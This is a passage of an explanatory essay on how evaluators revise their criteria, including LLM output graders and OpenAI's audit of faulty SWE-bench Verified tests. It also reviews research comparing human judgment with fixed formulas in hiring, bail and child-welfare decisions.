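Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants had a criterion that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

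All the participants had a criterion about hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another accepted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked only for the hash sign and so agreed with the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs.

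The hashtag case looks like a reasoned change, because the criterion was ambiguous and the ambiguity became visible only when an output fell between the two readings. The proper-noun case is harder to judge, because the two participants may have realised that one stray common noun does little harm, or they may have got used to the model's repeated mistake.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs, and they doubt that more time would have changed this. A study of nine people working for 40 minutes cannot establish that much. All nine had answered a Twitter post aimed at people interested in this problem, and most were writing checks for a task that was not their own. Only three revised their criteria in a second round. Someone who graded the same kind of output for a year might well settle on fixed criteria.

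The think-aloud sessions also did not test whether the later criteria were better. A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer. On 100 product descriptions, a fully automated tool wrote nine checks, which caught 49 per cent of the bad descriptions. With criteria chosen by the researchers, EvalGen used four checks and caught 73 per cent. Both sets wrongly failed 39 per cent of the good descriptions. On a second task, extracting information from 84 medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks to the automated tool's five but caught no more of the bad outputs. The researchers also decided which outputs were bad, which gave their criteria an advantage.

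### Before and after seeing the answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the criteria people write before seeing any output from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. For each of three tasks, such as giving dietary advice to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, participants first saw only the request and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three chatbots' answers and could refine their criteria or add new ones. Five language models went through the same two stages.

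The dietitians used their specialist knowledge from the start. One wanted the chatbot to recommend only cereals with less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar. After reading the answers, both experts and lay people added criteria in response to errors and gaps. One dietitian added a criterion that excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer about losing weight recommended diets she considered potentially harmful. The language models mostly based their criteria on what was already in the answers. One of their criteria required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted the chatbot to avoid.

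People also took criteria from the answers in front of them. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand before reading any answers, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. Lay people often asked for clear layouts from the start, but the experts did so only after seeing answers that had them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore wonder how much of this is real criteria drift and how much is overfitting, in which the criteria fit three particular answers instead of the task.

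The study cannot show whether reading the answers led people to add criteria, because everyone who reconsidered the criteria had also just read the answers. A comparison group that reread only the request would have shown how many new criteria come from having another 15 minutes to think. The researchers also did not test whether the later criteria led to more reliable grading. The language models date from 2024 and had deliberately minimal instructions, so current models might write much better criteria.

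Some changes may also not appear in the written criteria. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners who were trying to get an automated judge to agree with them. Some made their criteria more specific or more general, but practitioners also changed their own judgments or switched to a different judge. A person who changes a verdict after seeing the automated judge's may have learned something or simply deferred to it, and the two will agree more often in either case.

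### The same idea, rated twice

If people's marks vary even when nothing has happened to change their minds, some apparent drift will be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this variation by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas for research projects in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the participants did not know that one would be repeated. They scored every idea on eight criteria, including originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, producing 7,938 ratings in all.

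For the overall mark of the repeated idea, the intraclass correlation was 0.586. This measure would be 1 if everyone gave the same mark both times, and about 0 if the first mark revealed nothing about the second. A person's mark typically contained an error of about 1.585 points, from which Zhang and colleagues calculated how far it would have to move before they could be 95 per cent confident of a real change:

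1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

So a researcher who gave an idea a 4 in the first round and an 8 in the second might not have changed their opinion of it.

The average mark for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 1.01. If there were no real shift, chance would produce a change at least this large about one time in eight. Whether the rise was statistically significant depended on how the researchers treated extreme values.

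They also estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall mark and whether its contribution had changed by the second round. In simplified form, their model was

overall mark = personal baseline + shift between rounds + sum of (weight + change in weight) × rating

where the sum covers the eight criteria and the changes apply only in the second round. None of the weights changed significantly. How well an idea applied to the stated problem and how clear it was mattered most, while how far it broke with established ways of thinking hardly mattered.

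The researchers gave the same text different marks in the two rounds, though they weighted the criteria roughly the same. Their ratings of clarity were especially inconsistent, with agreement between rounds of only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a dynamic process with stable priorities and a shifting baseline, rather than unreliable noise. Unstable scoring seems a better explanation, because researchers who had changed their minds about what makes a good idea would have given some criteria more weight and others less.

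However, the study could have missed some real changes in the researchers' criteria. The survey listed the same eight criteria both times, so researchers could not add new ones. The analysis also estimated a single set of weights for the whole group. If half the researchers had come to value originality more and the other half less, the two changes would have cancelled out.

Noise of this kind matters to anyone who tunes a system to people's ratings. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system's automated evaluator to match the first set of human ratings, then used it to choose six ideas for each person from the same pool of 100 as before. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. To correct for drift, they calculated for each person

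corrected gain = change in the AI ideas' average mark − change in the repeated idea's mark

The average corrected gain was −0.16, so the apparent improvement disappeared. Among ideas that appeared in only one selection, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was not significant.

The correction is fairly weak because it subtracts a rise that may have been due to chance and depends on one repeated idea per person. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected gain ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is still possible. Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, and their marks rose by an average of only 0.13 points. This is some evidence that familiarity with the survey did not cause the larger rise, but the interval extended to 0.51, so familiarity can't be ruled out.

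### Redefining merit to suit a candidate

People can also deliberately change their criteria to favour someone, and give another reason for the change. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked each participant to assess an applicant for the job of police chief, either a man or a woman. The applicant was either streetwise but had little formal education, or well educated but had little street experience.

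Participants redefined what the job required to match whatever strengths the man had, rather than seeing the man and the woman as having different strengths. They considered education more important when the male applicant was educated than when he was not, but the female applicant got no such benefit. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the bias favoured the woman.

Uhlmann and Cohen could detect this bias only by varying the applicant's sex and qualifications and comparing the groups. A police chief needs to know the streets and also needs to understand budgets and the law, so either choice of criteria is easy to defend. Questioning one participant therefore could not have revealed the bias.

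In a further experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned whether the applicant was a man or a woman, and the discrimination disappeared. This result strongly supports fixing criteria in advance, at least when evaluators have a favourite. The applicants were fictional, though, and participants did not have to work with whoever they chose. Committing beforehand also does not correct a criterion that was unfair to begin with, such as a height requirement for police chiefs that would exclude most women.

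Knowing whom a criterion would help misled the people choosing a police chief, whereas seeing examples helped Shankar and colleagues' participants, who regretted fixing their criteria too early. These results need not conflict, because an organisation can often provide examples without revealing whom a criterion would help. The river charity could give its panel twenty old proposals with the names removed, let the members argue about what should count, and have them fix the criteria before they open this year's applications. Szymanski and colleagues similarly recommend that experts write criteria before they see any answers, then return later to look for errors and omissions.

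If none of the twenty old proposals contained anything like the anglers' frozen jars, the panel would still settle on the wrong criteria, so it also needs an honest way to change them late.

### A benchmark with faulty tests

OpenAI made a late change of this kind to the criteria it used to judge its own models. SWE-bench, the source of some of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, gives a model a description of a problem in a real program and uses hidden tests to check whether the model has fixed it. OpenAI found that these tests were often too specific and could reject correct repairs. In 2024 it had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three engineers and kept 500 as an improved version called SWE-bench Verified.

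OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then gave up on the improved version as well. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame for the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks:

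- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5 per cent).** One task asked for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name would fail.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8 per cent).** Another task described one of three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests checked for all three.
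- **Other faults (5.1 per cent).**

The Decoder reported the 59.4 per cent as a share of the whole benchmark, but it applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited in this way. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI also found that some models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions, so a higher score might partly reflect memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after auditing SWE-bench Pro as well.

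This is a better example of reasoned revision than the proper nouns. OpenAI still wanted to know how well models write software, and the engineers showed that the tests weren't measuring this. Anyone can check their reasons by reading a task description and seeing that it omits the required name. The discovery also shows that human review can miss such faults, since all 138 tasks had passed the review in 2024 and the engineers looked again because capable models kept failing.

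Auditing only the tasks that a model failed creates its own bias. The audit can find tests that reject good repairs, but it is unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones, because most of those will be among the tasks the model appeared to solve. OpenAI was like an evaluator who questions the job requirements only when a favoured applicant fails to meet them. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a motive, since a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make competitors, especially those with open-source models, look better than they are.

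On the other hand, OpenAI's evidence about leaked answers also counted against its own model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible, and that in one of them the model's written reasoning used knowledge of later changes to the program. A company that only wanted to improve its reputation would have had little reason to publish that.

### Telling revision from noise and bias

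To show that evaluators revise their criteria for good reasons, a researcher has to rule out both ordinary inconsistency and favouritism. The river charity's proposals could provide the material for such an experiment, with invented numbers here to show how it would work:

1. **Measure the noise.** Two hundred reviewers mark the same 30 proposals and write down their criteria. A month later, half of them read a proposal of an unfamiliar kind, such as the anglers', and the other half read an ordinary one. Everyone then marks the original 30 again. If 15 per cent of the decisions change in the group that read the ordinary proposal and 22 per cent change in the other, only the extra 7 points are evidence that the unfamiliar proposal had an effect.
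2. **See whether the marks follow the reason.** Before marking the 30 again, reviewers write down any change in their criteria and the reason for it. Those who now value irreplaceable records should raise their marks for old proposals that contain such records and leave the others roughly where they were. If all their marks go up, they have probably just become more lenient.
3. **Vary who benefits.** Some reviewers read that the frozen jars belong to an angling club, and others that they belong to a famous university. If 60 per cent add a criterion for irreplaceable records when the university has the jars, but only 20 per cent do so when the club has them, much of the change is due to the applicant's name.
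4. **Try the new criteria on fresh cases.** The researcher applies the old and new criteria to past projects that the reviewers have not seen and whose results the charity already knows. Better criteria should select projects that did more to clean up the river.

Zhang and colleagues repeated a case but did not introduce a new kind of case between the two rounds. Shankar and colleagues' participants came across new kinds of output, but the researchers did not measure how much the participants' grades would have varied without them. Uhlmann and Cohen varied who would benefit, but they were testing for bias and did not examine whether any of the redefined criteria would have led to the choice of a better police chief.

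An organisation without two hundred reviewers can still use parts of this design. The charity could require a panel member who wants a new criterion to explain it to a colleague who has not seen the applicants' names. If the colleague agrees, the panel should mark every proposal again, including any that will lose a grant as a result. OpenAI could have audited a random sample of the tasks its model solved alongside the ones it failed.

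The fourth step works only if the goal stays the same, because results recorded under the old goal cannot justify a new one. The other steps would still show whether reviewers had applied a new goal consistently and without regard to who gained from it. None of the steps requires human reviewers, so researchers could run the same experiment on language models and compare them directly with humans.

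## Comparisons of human judgment with fixed rules

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book comparing two ways to forecast individual behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the method he called clinical, a clinician reads the person's file and forms an opinion, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the method he called statistical, a clerk puts the same facts through an equation or looks them up in a table. Many later writers call this second method mechanical.

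Meehl knew of about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's for the same people. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, after a correction to the scoring of one study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

The formulas' lead over clinicians was usually small. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did so in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Even then, the formula has a practical advantage because a clerk can apply it, and a clerk's time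 costs less than a clinician's.

Some clinicians objected that group frequencies are no guide to a single patient. This is hard to accept as a claim about accuracy, since a patient choosing between operations with death rates of 2 and 15 per cent would be foolish to ignore the rates because the surgeon will operate only once. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with answering a range of objections and finds that his early conclusion has held up. Binns's idea of individual justice is a moral version of the objection, which evidence about accuracy cannot settle.

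### Hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples of workers and students from 17 studies. Each study compared a formula's predictions and experts' predictions with the same later outcome. The table gives the average correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

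| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent, because its correlation of 0.44 is about 1.6 times the experts' 0.28. The improvement would seem smaller to a manager. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the formula would rank two randomly chosen applicants correctly about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the experts. The gain adds up over many decisions. If the invented employer picked fifty people from a thousand, those chosen by the formula would perform on average about 0.9 standard deviations above the typical applicant, compared with 0.6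 for those chosen by the experts.

Kuncel and colleagues held the formulas to a fairly strict standard. They left out any case in which the formula used information that the experts lacked, and in many studies the experts knew more. They also reduced the formulas' correlations, since a formula fitted to one group of people usually does worse on another. With the largest reduction, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the outcomes, but the experts did not overtake them.

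By my count, the experts did better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples before these reductions. In that sample, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated at 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula, but the faculty had one measure of achievement that the formula did not use. In eight samples, the formula gave every component equal weight and still beat the experts each time, so clever weighting cannot explain its success there.

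The evidence is limited despite the number of studies. Several of the studies are more than fifty years old, and the experts' figure for other academic outcomes comes from 161 students. The job-performance figures also depend largely on supervisors' ratings, which leave out anything the supervisor doesn't notice.

### Why experts do worse with the same facts

Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' disadvantage with the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s. A researcher asks an expert to rate a hundred applicants, then fits a formula to the ratings. This formula captures the weights that the expert usually gives to each fact. The researcher fits another formula to what the applicants went on to do. The expert's accuracy then breaks down as follows:

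accuracy = G × Rₛ × Rₑ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how consistently the expert sticks to their own usual weights. G is how closely those weights match the best formula's. C measures insight that neither the formula nor the expert's usual weights capture. It is high if the applicants whom the expert rates higher than those weights predict also do better than the best formula predicts.

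An expert might have sensible weights (G = 0.9) but apply them unevenly (Rₛ = 0.7), in a job where the best formula reaches an accuracy of 0.5. With no extra insight (C = 0), the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32. To match the formula, the expert would need a C of about 0.3. According to research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, C is typically zero or very small.

A formula fitted to an expert's own ratings usually predicts better than the expert does. It gives factors such as experience the weight the expert usually gives them, but it keeps those weights the same from day to day. If the expert's departures from the usual weights were mostly insight, removing them would make the predictions worse.

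Essay-grading software trained on teachers' marks copies the teachers' judgment. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* accepts that such software can smooth out inconsistencies between graders. But the software will also miss whatever the teachers habitually overlooked, and anything they noticed too rarely to leave a pattern in the marks.

People can still contribute to a decision made by formula. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it, and many of the successful formulas included interviewers' ratings. The support centre could have an interviewer rate each applicant's patience after a practice call, then have a clerk add the rating to the other scores. If managers set the weights by hand, patience could count even though nobody has recorded an outcome that reflects it. But the employer would then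 have no outcome against which to check the weights.

Some defenders of expert judgment argue that jobs change while an equation stays the same. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong. They add that if a job did change suddenly, an expert could change the equation's weights, and the revised equation would still outperform the expert's case-by-case opinion.

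This last reply is the most useful because it separates changing the criteria from applying them. Someone notices that the work has changed, alters the rule, and applies the new one to everybody. This doesn't help an applicant whose best quality the current rule leaves out, since that person needs an exception now.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which a person ought to overrule a formula. The formula forecasts that someone will go to the cinema, but that person has a broken leg. Anyone who knew about the leg would reject the forecast, whereas the formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

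The exception is safe because anyone can check the fact and its effect is nearly certain. The facts that tempt a manager to overrule a hiring test rarely meet both conditions. An applicant may seem distracted or have an unusually warm handshake, and the manager has to guess how either relates to the applicant's ability to answer telephones.

Reversing a formula's yes-or-no forecast helps only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that particular case. A reviewer can have some insight into the formula's mistakes without reaching that standard. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 forecasts, 800 of them right, and a reviewer reverses 100. If the reviewer has no insight, about 80 of those will have been right and 20 wrong, so the number of correct forecasts falls to about 740. A reviewer who is twice as good at finding errors will reverse 40 wrong forecasts and 60 right ones, which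 still lowers the total to 780.

Managers also have trouble learning from bad exceptions. A manager who passes over a high scorer rarely finds out how that person would have done, and can blame a disappointing hire on bad luck. The successful exceptions stay in the office, where the manager keeps seeing them as evidence of good judgment.

The effect of the anglers' frozen samples is less certain than the effect of a broken leg. A panel member can be sure that nobody else has the samples and still not know whether they will help to clean up the river.

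### Managers who hired against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) directly tested whether managers in ordinary firms make too many exceptions. They studied 15 firms with low-skilled service jobs, much like the invented employer. The firms introduced a job test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked.

Locations began using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* covers 131 locations and reports that people hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer.

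The researchers then counted how often managers made exceptions, which meant hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know something the test leaves out.

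The finding compares managers' average results, so some exceptions may have been excellent. It also depends on how applicant pools are compared. A manager at an unpleasant location might have trouble getting green applicants to accept, which would produce more apparent exceptions and more employee departures without any bad judgment by the manager.

The outcome here was length of service, so managers might have been accepting shorter service in exchange for better workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked this where they had a measure of output per hour, and managers who made more exceptions did not appear to have hired more productive people. That removes the most obvious defence of the exceptions. But output per hour can also fail to reflect patience, and a patient worker may well take longer over a call.

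NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a research summary, raises the possibility that managers' preferences differ from the firm's interests. A manager who hires someone because they would be pleasant company on the night shift is pursuing an aim that the test omits and the employer never asked for.

### Bail decisions with missing outcomes

Comparing judges with a formula is harder, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Researchers know how released defendants behaved, but they have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If judges jail people for good reasons that do not appear in the records, the jailed defendants may be more dangerous than their records indicate.

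In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to train a formula that predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges were to consider under New York law. They then used differences in leniency among judges, to whom defendants were assigned almost at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, with invented numbers. Since the two judges get similar defendants, the comparison can work like this:

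1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. Researchers know how all of them behaved.
2. Have the formula pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and treat them as jailed.
3. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 80.
4. Compare that number with the missed court dates among the strict judge's 80.

If the formula's group misses fewer court dates, the formula chose the extra ten defendants to jail better than the strict judge did. The method does not require guessing how a jailed defendant would have behaved, but it cannot show what would happen if a court used the formula to release people whom even lenient judges would jail.

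To estimate the effect of a full change of policy, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In their simulations, the change reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here includes failing to appear in court. Part of the gain arose because judges had released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

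These gains are simulated, and a judge who receives a score may not follow it. The effect of a real policy change can also be hard to isolate. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67 per cent since the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They also warn that courts often introduce such scores alongside other reforms, so the score may explain only part of the fall.

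### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge may release a risky defendant because jail would leave three children without a parent. If the defendant then misses the court date, a comparison between the judge and a formula that predicts missed court dates counts the release as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted-payoff bias*. It arises when a decision-maker cares about several results but the researcher scores both the decision-maker and the formula only on the one that the formula predicts.

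In the simplest case, suppose a judge wants to minimise

harm = missed court dates + k × harm to families

where k is the weight the judge gives to families. The formula minimises only the missed dates. Unless k is zero or the two aims never conflict, the formula should win on missed dates even against a judge with perfect knowledge. Its victory would then show that the two sides were trying to do different things.

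Kleinberg and colleagues looked for aims that might explain the judges' choices, such as a particular concern with violent crime or a wish to avoid worsening racial inequality. But they found that the formula could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and that a court could obtain gains while also reducing racial disparities.

Those checks rule out two of the most plausible defences, so a critic now has to name some other aim for which the judges gave up so much safety. The researchers could not check every aim, and court records rarely show who looks after a defendant's children. But the judges' inconsistency makes a hidden aim less likely to explain everything, since two judges who both cared about families should tend to release the same parents.

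### The judges who beat the algorithm

An average can hide a few skilled people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It estimates how each judge's overrides changed the rate of pretrial misconduct, compared with what the algorithm would have achieved.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these successful judges were more likely than the others to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. An example of overreacting would be a judge becoming stricter with everybody after one released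 defendant commits a shocking crime.

Some bail hearings involve unusual facts that a fixed rule leaves out and that justify departing from it, and some judges can recognize them. A court might want to let only those judges override the rule, but it would need a long record of each judge's decisions to tell skill from luck, since the less successful judges may be just as confident.

The researchers could credit these judges for their private information because it improved the recorded outcome. Knowing an *omitted fact* can help a person predict the target variable better than the formula does. But a judge who pursues an *omitted aim*, such as keeping a family together, gets no credit for it, however well informed the judge may be.

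### When the displayed score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A computer model gives them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the model miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores. They found that staff had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

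This is better evidence of independent judgment than most, because the fault created something close to a natural experiment. The staff noticed, at least some of the time, that a score did not fit what they knew of the case. But De-Arteaga and colleagues identified wrong scores by comparing them with the model's own correct output, so the finding does not show that the staff would have improved on a correctly calculated score.

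Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed staff who used the same tool. The model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years, but workers said they mainly had to decide whether the child was safe now and whether the report called for an investigation.

Suppose a caller reports that a four-year-old is alone in a flat tonight, and the family has no earlier record. The two-year risk may be low, but someone should still go to the flat. A worker can therefore override the low score without doubting the forecast. If a researcher counts every investigation that does not lead to removal as an error, that worker will look worse than the model, even though the worker was right to consider whether the child needed help tonight.

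The interviews show that the workers distinguish the two questions, but interviews can't establish how well the workers answer their own. Workers who want to keep their discretion also have a reason to describe it favourably.

### One column for two aims

Suppose an employer's managers hire 80 people on a formula's advice and 20 against it. After a year, 56 of the 80 (70 per cent) are still there, but only 10 of the 20 (50 per cent) are. An analyst who has only the employer's personnel files will conclude that overriding the formula was a mistake.

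Suppose the employer also asks callers whether the person they spoke to solved their problem and treated them well. Among callers served by the formula's choices, 75 per cent say yes. If the figure for the managers' exceptions is also 75 per cent, the managers have given up 20 points of retention for no improvement that callers noticed. If it is 90 per cent, they have given up the same 20 points for a 15-point gain in caller satisfaction. Retention data alone cannot distinguish these cases, because retention is the same in both.

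Without the callers' answers, there is no evidence that the managers' choices served an omitted aim such as patience. Saying that the managers must have been looking for patience is not enough, because the same defence would excuse any bad choice, including a biased one like those in Uhlmann and Cohen's police-chief experiment.

To settle the matter, the employer needs another measure in its records. The auditors of the health programme had such a measure in the hospital's count of illnesses.

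### Measuring several outcomes

When a comparison measures two or more outcomes, the evaluator can first check whether the managers or the formula did better on all of them. If the formula's hires stay longer, solve more problems and upset fewer callers, the managers can defend their choices only by pointing to an aim that nobody measured. If each side does better on some outcomes, the evaluator can state the trade-off, as with the 20 points of retention above, and let the employer decide whether it was worthwhile.

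*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions at the Allegheny hotline with what would have happened if staff had followed the algorithm alone. The difference between the shares of Black and White children whose cases went forward for investigation was 9 per cent under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm's. A comparison of accuracy would not have shown this. Whether the smaller gap was better for the children depends on whether the county investigated the right ones, so the gap needs to be measured alongside safety.

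An organisation can get much stronger evidence on overrides by randomising which ones take effect. When a manager wants to make an exception, the manager writes down the reason, and a lottery decides whether the exception stands. With 200 requests, about 100 jobs would go to the managers' choices and about 100 to the formula's. Both groups would come from the same sort of disputed case, which the comparison between managers in *Discretion in Hiring* could not guarantee. The evaluator can also use the written reasons to decide what to measure. If a manager wrote "very patient on the practice call", for example, the evaluator could ask callers whether that worker is patient.

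The lottery would be unacceptable for some decisions, such as whether to visit a child whom a hotline worker believes to be in danger. It would also miss cases in which a manager wants to make an exception but doesn't bother to ask.

Trials of whole systems test whether people are better off with the software in place. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. By contrast, an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found weak or no effects on their success.

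If staff ignore the software, a trial also can't show how good its recommendations are, because it measures only the effect of offering the tool. In another study that Liu and colleagues mention, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended training and employment programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely disregarded it. Liu and colleagues point out that front-line staff may ignore a system when they disagree with its goals, so low use might be a sign that the system leaves out an aim.

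### Field experiments in hiring

Recent hiring experiments increasingly record several outcomes. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers and 18 per cent more people starting work. The share of all applicants still employed after 30 days rose by 17 per cent because more people started, and those who started stayed about as often as before. Filling more posts without any visible loss in early retention is valuable, but it is not evidence that the interviews produced better matches.

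The experiment also reversed the division of labour that Kuncel and colleagues recommend, by having software collect the information and people combine it. According to Jabarian and Henkel, the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, and recruiters then gave more weight to standardised test scores. Applicants were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviewers. A natural next step would be to measure how the new staff treated angry callers, since thirty days of employment is a poor substitute for that measure.

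In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job either to ordinary CV screening or to a process that began with an AI-led video interview. Applicants who got through either process had the same final interview, with interviewers who did not know which process they had been through. In the final interview, 53 per cent of those from the AI process passed, compared with 29 per cent of those from CV screening.

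This study used human judgment as the outcome instead of testing it as a method. The result is good evidence that the AI interview picked people human interviewers would like. If those interviewers overvalued confident talkers, an AI interview that did the same would score well. Detecting this would require a record of the programmers' later work.
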